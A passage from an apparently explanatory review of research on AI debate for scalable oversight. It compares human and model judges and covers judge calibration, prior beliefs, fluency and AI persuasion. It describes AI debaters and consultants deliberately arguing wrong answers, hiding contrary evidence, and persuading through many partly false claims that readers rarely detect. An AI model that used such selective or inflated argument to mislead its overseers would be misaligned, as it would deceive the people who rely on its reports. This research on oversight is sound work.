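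The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had the extracts. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and Khan and colleagues compared it with consultancy and with no arguments. Neither of these two teams repeated the earlier test with human judges, but Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with a model judge. The model was more accurate with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, which agrees with the earlier null results. Debate may therefore succeed mainly because rival debaters find the relevant evidence for both sides, and less because judges follow their reasoning.

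The amount of quotation cannot explain the result, because the human consultants quoted more than the human debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with the consultants. Which lines the judge sees matters more, and an opponent can quote the ones that a consultant would leave out.

Michael and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the difference. Their debaters never knew which round would be the last, so an opponent might have a chance to rebut any lie, while the earlier debates stopped after one rebuttal. Their judges could also ask questions. Later evidence gives little support to either explanation. Khan and colleagues found that people judged debates equally well with and without asking questions, and that model judges did best after only one or two rounds. But they did not vary the number of rounds for human judges, and no experiment has changed these features one at a time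 with the same people.

It is unclear why model debaters helped people in one experiment and not in the other. Selecting the best of 16 drafts does not seem to explain the difference. In their first practice experiment, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-32k, as Michael and colleagues had, and did not choose among drafts, yet debate still beat consultancy. Differences in the instructions to the debaters or the fixed number of rounds may have mattered. The earlier study may also have had too few debates between models to detect the benefit.

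### How sure the judges were

A supervisor who can't check the answer needs to know which verdicts to trust. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who read debates were right more often than their stated confidence implied, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. In debates where people could not ask questions, excluding the verdicts they were unsure of raised their accuracy to 94%.

People are not always so cautious. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges of human debates were underconfident when they stated less than 90% confidence, but overconfident above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues capped judges' stated confidence at 95%, which may have kept them out of the range where the earlier judges went wrong. The cap would also make a judge who was nearly always right look slightly underconfident.

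Confident mistakes sharply lowered judges' scores in the earlier study. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at once and answered 50% would score −1, while one who put 95% on the wrong answer would score about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies. They were right in 74% of consultancies, but their confident errors and the penalty for extra rounds brought their average below the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% at once.

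Michael and colleagues also measured calibration more directly. They grouped final verdicts by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 11 percentage points for human debates and 17 for human consultancies, so debate improved judges' calibration as well as their accuracy.

The contrast between people and GPT-4-Turbo is harder to interpret, because people stated their confidence while Khan and colleagues inferred the model's from its answer probabilities. They expected better-calibrated probabilities from an earlier version of the model, from before it was trained as a chat assistant. They could not use that version because it was so biased toward the first position that it always chose "A". The overconfidence was therefore shown for only one model and one way of measuring confidence.

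### How people decide and where they go wrong

Sixteen of the judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues answered a survey during the practice period. Of these, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, and 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues also developed a rule of their own, usually deciding against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. The rule sometimes failed. In one case, the debater with the right answer had misread the story, and in others the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied.

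Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and recorded what had contributed to each. Khan and colleagues reviewed 161, all from sessions with GPT-4-Turbo. Michael and colleagues reviewed sessions between people, which produced only about 25 wrong verdicts in debates and a similar number in consultancies. The columns do not add up to 100% because a verdict could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Debate, human debaters | Debate, model debaters | Consultancy, human consultant | Consultancy, model consultant |
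|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side chose poor evidence | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Correct side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 26% | 0% | – |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Judge could not draw out key evidence | – | – | 52% | 74% |

The most common problem in debates was that the correct side argued badly. The story often contained a line that would have settled the question, but the model defending the right answer failed to quote it, sometimes repeating an earlier quotation instead. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters were limiting accuracy. Better debaters would presumably find such lines more often, but they would also argue the wrong side better.

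That conclusion may understate the judges' share of the blame. The researchers knew the right answer when they read the transcripts, which makes a missing quotation easier to spot. GPT-4-Turbo also got about twice as many debates wrong as people did, so the outcome depended heavily on who was judging. Some errors were clearly the judge's, such as misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence. In 4% of wrongly judged debates, the judge's explanation showed that they had meant to pick the other answer.

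Some right answers are hard to defend with quotations, and this contributed to 26% of the wrong verdicts on model debates. For example, in one question used by Parrish and colleagues, the wrong answer was that an alien ship meant to deliver its passengers to bounty hunters, and the other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who can't see the story can't check this reply, because no quotation can show that something is absent from the story.

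In consultancies, judges made most of their mistakes because they never saw some of the evidence. A dishonest consultant could quote lines that seemed to support its answer and avoid those that contradicted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but usually didn't get it, and then had to guess whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. In 14% of wrongly judged consultancies, the judge accepted the consultant's answer without any plausible evidence.

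People also ended debates too soon when they could choose when to stop. In a third of the wrongly judged human debates, the judge ended the session after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had just persuaded them. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three partly to prevent this. Requiring one more round after a judge switches sides would be another simple remedy.

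Michael and colleagues attributed only 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates to rhetoric and style, which is two of about 25. This is likely an undercount, since judges persuaded by good prose will usually explain their choice by the argument it contained.

### How far the human advantage extends

Selection and practice probably account for part of the result. The 21 judges were selected from 30 recruits, trained, and had spent weeks on similar debates. Individual ability can also matter a great deal. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges made no mistakes in 36 human debates, and everyone in the better half was at least 90% accurate, so the weaker half must have fallen well below the 84% average. People hired without selection or training would probably be less than 88% accurate.

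GPT-4-Turbo had less preparation than the human judges. Khan and colleagues had refined its instructions during the project, but it saw no worked examples in the main comparison. In a separate test, they showed it two to four earlier debates with the correct verdicts, and its accuracy rose by about 6 points. That is half of people's lead in debates, although the gain might have been different on the 47 questions in the main test. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of judge the same practice.

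The number of questions limits how precisely we can estimate the lead. If we treat each question as an independent trial, the model's 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 24-point lead in consultancy is twice as large as the lead in debate, and is less likely to be due to which questions the researchers chose.

Software checked every quotation against the story, a protection that few real disputes would give their judges. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check the dishonest side could make up a different story. The researchers had also kept only questions with clear answers. The 88% therefore applies to disputes that a trusted text can settle and in which a program can confirm what the text contains. The human judges also had no stake in the answer and no earlier opinion about it.

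Khan and colleagues ran their comparison in December 2023 and January 2024, and the model judge they used, a November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, is now old. More capable judges did better in their tests, so a current model might well narrow or close the gap, but that is a guess. A search found no repetition of the comparison with model judges from 2025 or 2026.

Three newer studies do not show whether people still judge better than models when the judge cannot see the evidence. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses debates about QuALITY texts hidden from the judge, but the judge is a model. Elasky and colleagues tested model judges on problems where nothing was hidden. Carro and colleagues come closest, with 507 people and model judges as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but their debaters had no source hidden from the judges either.

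Anyone repeating the experiment will also have to check that the model doesn't already know the story. The stories are in the public domain and freely available online, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had likely read them in training. GPT-4-Turbo's baseline of 48% gives no sign that it remembered them, but a newer model might remember more. Using stories written after the model was trained would avoid the problem.

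## People and models compared on claims about which judges already hold a belief

People judging whether masks work or whether a drug is safe usually have an opinion beforehand, unlike those who judged debates about hidden stories. Two experiments have compared people and models as judges of claims like these. Both asked judges to choose between two answers, so neither shows how a prior belief would affect a written synthesis.

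### How a belief affects a verdict

Suppose the judge of the footbridge debate grew up in the town, always heard that the council ran out of money, and gives the flood a 20% chance of being the cause. The debate produces evidence that is three times as likely if the flood was the cause as if it wasn't. The odds on the flood rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. This judge has weighed the evidence correctly but still gives the wrong answer, because the initial belief was too strong for one debate to overturn.

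A less even-handed judge also starts at 20% but looks harder for faults in the evidence for the flood. This judge treats the evidence as only one and a half times as likely if the flood happened as if it didn't, and ends at 27%. Psychologists call this uneven treatment of evidence biased assimilation.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave the classic demonstration in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They showed two supposed studies of whether capital punishment deters crime to 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed it. One study confirmed the student's view and the other contradicted it. Students on both sides found the results and methods that confirmed their own view more convincing, and their beliefs shifted further toward that view. The researchers concluded that the same mixed evidence can push people who disagree further apart.

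Later work supports the finding that people rate evidence more favorably when it fits their beliefs (biased assimilation) more strongly than the finding that mixed evidence pushes opposing views further apart. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, found that people with moderate views seldom become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

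In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, thought of more objections to them and so judged them weaker. A debate might offset this bias because the opponent also attacks arguments that the judge would have accepted without objection, whereas a consultant argues unopposed.

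Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people what they believed about eight political claims and had them rate an argument for each. In the first two experiments, good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People could tell them apart, but according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement with the reader's belief affected the ratings about three times as much as quality did.

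A third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Readers still gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning.

These readers saw one argument at a time, with no reply from an opponent, on political questions such as whether abortion should be legal. Their ratings therefore show that belief affects how good an argument seems, but not how often it leads a judge to a false answer. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) did study debates, between people online, and also found that readers' prior beliefs mattered more than the debaters' language. Someone whose beliefs affect their ratings could still pick the right answer and then write a synthesis that gives unwelcome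 arguments less credit than they deserve.

### Mainstream and skeptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States, shortlisted 158 and kept 68. Half held mainstream views, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

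The judges had to decide whether claims about the disease were true or false. The researchers chose 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants. Each session lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions. There was information asymmetry because the models could cite web pages that the judges did not have. But the side arguing for the false answer drew on misinformation sites, so a citation was much weaker evidence than a verified quotation from a story.

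The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' general belief | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |

The improvements of 15.2 and 4.7 points given for the two groups in the paper's summary are the differences between debate and consultancy at the end. Debate itself raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups.

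Debate's advantage differed between the two groups because consultants misled mainstream judges more. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident AI system. The difference may also be due to chance, because the test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

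More surprisingly, the two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's general outlook was a poor predictor of whether the judge would be right about a particular claim. For example, someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks, while a skeptic may accept it for the wrong reason. Debate helped people of both outlooks, but the experiment is a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief about the claim being debated.

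The judges' initial confidence is a better test. After a debate, 61.5% of judges who had been wrong and less than 40% confident switched to the right answer, compared with 33.3% of those who had been wrong and at least 70% confident. For the more confident group, debate had no advantage over consultancy, after which 41.9% switched (p = 0.29 for the difference).

Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over the debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over the consultancies. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the judges did worse than that before the debates and slightly better afterward. They remained overconfident, most of all when their stated confidence was above 80%.

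The comparison with consultancy has a serious weakness, because the judges in the debates were more careful and more practiced. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges' accuracy before the debates was only about 2 points higher than before the consultancies, but careful judges may gain more from arguments. The improvement from 63.2% to 70.1% does not depend on this comparison, though it comes from judges chosen for their diligence.

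### Model judges with human profiles

The same study tested models as judges of the COVID-19 debates. GPT-4o with ordinary instructions was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, about the same as people's 70.1%. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each human judge's profile, including age, education, politics and beliefs about the pandemic, and told it to judge as that person. Its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters were also given the profile.

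It is unclear why playing an ordinary person, often a skeptic, should make a model more accurate. GPT-4o's verdicts on the debates do not suggest that the personas made it behave more like the people they described. It agreed with the human judges on 67.9% of debates without a persona and 66.1% with one. If the human and persona judges had made their mistakes independently, their accuracy alone would have produced agreement of about 61%. The personas seem to have worked as a helpful prompt, and the persona judges' accuracy of 78.5% is little evidence of how well a model can stand in for a particular kind of person.

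The figure also provides little evidence about supervising a more able system, because GPT-4o was judging its own arguments. We can't attribute the whole figure to the debates either, because GPT-4o was probably trained on much of the news coverage and scientific research published about the pandemic over several years.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the model tests on 184 claims about climate change, without human judges. Again, accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, and it was steadier under debate. But about four in five of these claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored nearly 80%. The results support the preference for debate over consultancy, but they do not extend the comparison between people and models.

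### People and little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues tied the general belief more closely to the disputed claim. They wrote one true and one false general statement about each of ten little-known developments in science and technology. For example, one pair of statements was that supersonic aircraft exist and that no one has managed to build a reliable one. For each topic, they also wrote ten pairs of more specific statements that fit these beliefs. One supersonic pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The first statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and the second was that it funded research and decided that such flights were not viable.

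Each participant chose between the general statements, then between the specific ones, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and answered the specific question again. Claude Opus 4.5, as debater or consultant, had three turns of up to 100 words and was not told what the judge believed. Each participant judged only one session, so they could not learn the debaters' habits as judges in the COVID-19 study could.

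People were evenly split between true and false general beliefs, and this divided them on the specific claims. Before the debates, those with the true general belief were right about the specific claims 61.7% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those with the false one.

Debate raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The difference is easier to see in the number of people who changed their minds:

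| Judges | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 92 who read a debate | 19 of the 54 who began wrong | 4 of the 38 who began right |
| 80 who took part in a consultancy | 16 of the 39 who began wrong | 18 of the 41 who began right |

Consultants moved people toward the truth about as often as away from it, as would be expected if judges followed the consultant without telling true arguments from false ones. Debates changed fewer minds, but mostly toward the truth. Even so, average confidence rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73) than in debate (from 58 to 68).

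Most of the improvement came from people with the false general belief, who rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own after correction for the study's many tests, since each group had fewer than 50 people. People with the false belief also had more room to improve because they started lower.

The small sample also limits the other conclusions. After the debates, 53 of 92 people (58%) were right, which is not clearly better than guessing, because the margin of error is about 10 points. The debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group and finished 9 points ahead, but the margin of error on that final lead is about 15 points. The evidence for debate therefore rests much more on the direction in which people changed their minds than on their final accuracy.

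That accuracy is far below the 88% that trained judges given verified quotations reached in the story experiment by Khan and colleagues. Most of the people in this study had no such training and read arguments of a few hundred words with nothing to check them against.

Judges were still right more often when they were confident. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read a debate before joining a panel. The combined group was right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when at least 85% confident, but only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level of confidence. People who began less confident improved by about 4 points more than the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

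Most participants were unsure from the start, with an average confidence of 58 out of 100. Carro and colleagues picked unfamiliar topics partly because they expected debate to work best on weak beliefs. Someone who vaguely supposes that supersonic flight never worked has little invested in the idea, whereas the undergraduates in the 1979 study cared about the death penalty. The improvement in this experiment is evidence that debate can correct a mistaken impression, but weaker evidence that it can correct a conviction.

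### Does the correction carry over to related claims?

A judge who changes an answer may have learned something about the topic or may only have followed the better speaker. To find out which, the researchers gave 89 other people a debate on one claim and then asked them about another claim on the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy in the 1970s might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could work out the answer.

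These people were right about 50.6% of the first claims before the debate and 58.4% of the related claims after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carried over to the related claims, since people who answered about the same claim they had seen debated were right 57.6% of the time. But the difference between 58.4% and 57.6% could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The 58.4% was also not significantly better than guessing, and the related claims may have been easier than the first ones.

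The design also made transfer easier. Each debater had to argue from the general belief behind its statement, so the side defending the ban on supersonic flights also had to argue that supersonic aircraft existed. In an ordinary dispute, a debater could win the narrow point without mentioning the broader one.

The answer key is also open to doubt. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources, but no expert in the field checked them. One general statement marked true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A reader who takes "organ" to mean a transplantable organ might reasonably disagree. If many statements are like this, some of the errors attributed to the judges come from the key.

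### What models did with the same debates

Models given no instruction about what to believe were correct far more often than people before the debate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the debate, with p-values corrected for multiple tests.

| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | .028 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
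| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | .044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did even worse in consultancy, where its accuracy fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%. All three small open models lost accuracy, mainly in the debates where the argument for the right answer came second. Their losses therefore come at least as much from favoring whichever argument they read first as from failing to weigh the arguments.

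The researchers also wanted to see whether models could recover from a false belief, but few of the stronger models had one, so they supplied it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each model judged the debates once with the true general belief and once with the false one.

| Judge | Told the true belief | Told the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
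| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

The same debates pushed GPT-5.2 toward the truth when it started with a true belief and away from it when it started with a false one, which at first looks like the polarization found in 1979. Claude Sonnet 4 moved in the same directions, but less.

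A simpler explanation is that the models were role-playing. GPT-5.2 answered about 85% of the questions correctly on its own, and a sentence in its prompt cannot have erased that knowledge. Its instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model balanced these two instructions.

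The debates may even have made it easier for a model to play the role of a judge with an assigned belief. Each debater argued openly from one of the general beliefs, so the judge could see from the transcript which specific answer went with its own. That would explain why GPT-5.2 followed its assigned belief more closely after the debate than before, whether the belief was true or false.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from the false belief to the right answer in some cases, and both improved significantly overall, but each still gave the wrong answer in more than 70% of the cases that started from the false belief. People with a false general belief ended at 44.4%. Their result is more meaningful because they actually held the belief.

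The researchers tried more forceful methods on the small open models, such as adding a demographic persona to the prompt or holding the model's internal activations close to those of a character such as a religious skeptic of science. Holding the activations did little by itself to give Llama and Qwen the false belief, and the combinations that worked better all included the written instruction. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the five methods, and it significantly lowered Qwen's accuracy under four of them.

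The personas in the COVID-19 study had the opposite effect, raising GPT-4o's accuracy even though half of them described skeptics. Those personas left the model free to decide each claim, whereas the prompts about little-known technologies implied a particular answer. Giving a model judge a human belief can therefore mean different things depending on the prompt's wording, and neither kind of prompt has been shown to make a model behave like a person who holds that belief.

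### Larger gains or better verdicts

People gained 16 points from debates about little-known technologies, while GPT-5.2 gained under 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6. Claude Sonnet 4 still finished 21 points ahead of people. Anyone who only wanted correct answers to these questions would have done better to ask a model. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time without any debate.

The models' lead probably comes from their training data, which the researchers think included the widely published facts about Concorde and the first image of a black hole. The models would lose this advantage on questions that nobody has answered yet, which are the kind scalable oversight is meant for. On those questions, the improvement during the debate matters more than the final score, because it shows whether the judge can learn something new from the arguments.

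But raw gains favor judges who start with lower accuracy, because they have more errors to correct. People initially got 58.7% of answers wrong, so they could have gained up to that many percentage points, while GPT-5.2 could have gained only 15.1. Debate removed a net 28% of people's errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's, so by this measure GPT-5.2 benefited slightly more than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 ended with 43% more errors than it began with, so the results here depend more on which model is judging than on whether the judge is a person or a model.

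The COVID-19 study provides less evidence for this comparison because it reports the model judges' final accuracy but not how much the debates changed their judgments. People and GPT-4o with ordinary instructions both finished with about 70% accuracy. For people, this meant 19% fewer errors than they started with.

When Khan and colleagues hid the evidence, which removed the model's head start, debate added 28 points for both people and GPT-4-Turbo. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies missing information than when it has to change a belief. This fits the model results, but their human judges improved even though many began with the wrong answer. Those judges also knew little about the topics, so the debates may have corrected them mainly by giving them new information.

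Carro and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the gap in ability between debater and judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to learn much from it, and the small open models may be too weak to follow its arguments. This explanation is tentative because the researchers never varied the debater. It also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 improved, since GPT-5.2 was one of the strongest judges and should have had little to learn. Testing the explanation would require giving the same judges debates by models of several strengths, on facts more recent than any of the judges' training data.

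## How fluent writing changes readers' verdicts

A judge who can't check an argument may go by how well it reads. Fluency, the ease with which a reader follows a text, can make a claim seem true, though it is no guide to whether the claim is true. Most of the evidence comes from people who rated a single answer or reported a change of opinion, and less comes from people who chose between two sides. None of it directly shows how good writing would affect a written synthesis.

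### Why easy text seems true

People read familiar things more easily than unfamiliar ones, so they can mistake ease of reading for familiarity. They also tend to treat familiar claims as true, which is generally sensible because people usually repeat true claims more often than false ones. Clear writing is also easy to read, so it can make a claim seem familiar, and therefore true, even to a reader who has never seen it before. In the footbridge debate, "The flood cracked the pier, so the council closed the bridge" may seem more likely to be true than a clumsy sentence that makes the same claim.

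The best-established evidence concerns repetition. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate how likely statements were to be true on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and Dechêne and colleagues confirmed it in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition makes statements more believable even when they contradict something the reader knows.

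In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz varied how easy statements were to read, without repeating any of them. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that contrasted strongly or weakly with the background. People judged the easier-to-read statements true slightly more often.

Making a transcript harder to read is unlikely to make its judge more careful. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people solved more trick math problems when the font was hard to read, as if the difficulty had made them think harder. But *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

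Judging a debate transcript differs from judging short trivia statements because the judge has reasons to weigh, as well as a sense of how easy the claims are to process. But the repetition effect could matter in consultancy, where a consultant can restate one claim every round with nobody to contradict it, whereas in a debate both sides repeat their claims.

Length, a confident tone and technical detail can also persuade readers by suggesting competence. Someone who knows little about bridges will usually struggle to write two confident pages about a pier, so readers reasonably take such pages as evidence of knowledge. But a model can write them in support of a wrong answer. Technical detail also tends to make a text harder to read, so if it persuades, it probably does so by suggesting expertise.

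### Tone and length when a model answers alone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone by telling models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. The models summarized news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 answers more carefully to estimate the true error rate.

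The crowd workers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment therefore changed content along with tone. The true error rates come from the researchers' own checks, which they concede were not strictly unbiased.

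Technical language did not hide errors in the same way. When the researchers told models to use long words and technical terms, they found fewer factual errors in the answers. Crowd workers noticed no significant difference, so if anything they gave the technical answers too little credit.

Readers' general impression of an answer could also affect their judgments of fact. The researchers sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. A debate judge who dislikes one side's writing might likewise find errors in it that aren't there.

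*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of explanations by keeping the model's answer the same and changing only the explanation. The nine versions combined three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each of 179 participants saw 40 answers, each in one of these versions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

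People trusted an answer more when it was worded more confidently and when its explanation was longer. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, a person who is guessing will rate the right one as more likely to be correct half the time. Participants did so about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

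The models' own internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, at 75% to 78% on the same measure. Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated a model that sounds unsure whenever its internal confidence is low, by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match that confidence. Among these, people's confidence more closely tracked whether the answers were right. This remedy works only if the model's goal is to inform its reader, and a debater assigned to the wrong answer has no incentive to sound unsure.

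A model's stated confidence can also make readers too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answer and stated confidence improved from 62% to 70% accuracy, but their average confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Their overconfidence grew from about 6 points to about 15.

### When a model simply says more

Models can also persuade people by the amount they write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again.

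The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them a further 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching did not significantly improve the debaters, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

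The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. These limits also cut the checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Confident wording does not explain the AI's lead. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The number of claims was a much better predictor, accounting for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved across 13 groups of persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. But those percentages come from only 13 averages, and the limit changed length, speed and number of claims at once, so we can't be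 sure which of them mattered.

It is also unclear why more claims should be more persuasive. Each one might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. Readers might also take the number itself as a sign of a strong case. Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 paper, *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, reports an experiment that supports the last explanation. Students who would not be affected by a proposed exam responded to the number of arguments for it, while students who might have to take the exam paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. Judges with a reason to get the answer right may therefore be harder to sway with more claims.

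Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who gives a verdict right after reading decides when the effect is strongest.

### Persuading and misleading

The policy positions had no known right answers, so the change in participants' opinions does not show that they were misled. They may have moved toward better views or worse ones. A supervisor should worry about whether the claims that persuaded them were true, and whether they could tell.

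*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined the accuracy of claims that 19 models made in conversations with 76,977 people. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to tell the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

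Selecting for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then used the reply it picked. This moved opinions by a further 2.3 points when the replies came from open models, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no link between persuasion and the number of false claims after accounting for the total number of claims.

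In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A reader would therefore meet six or seven false claims instead of about one. Readers seem poor at noticing them. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

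When a question has a right answer, we can separate persuading from misleading exactly. In a consultancy where the consultant argues for the right answer half the time,

accuracy = (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2

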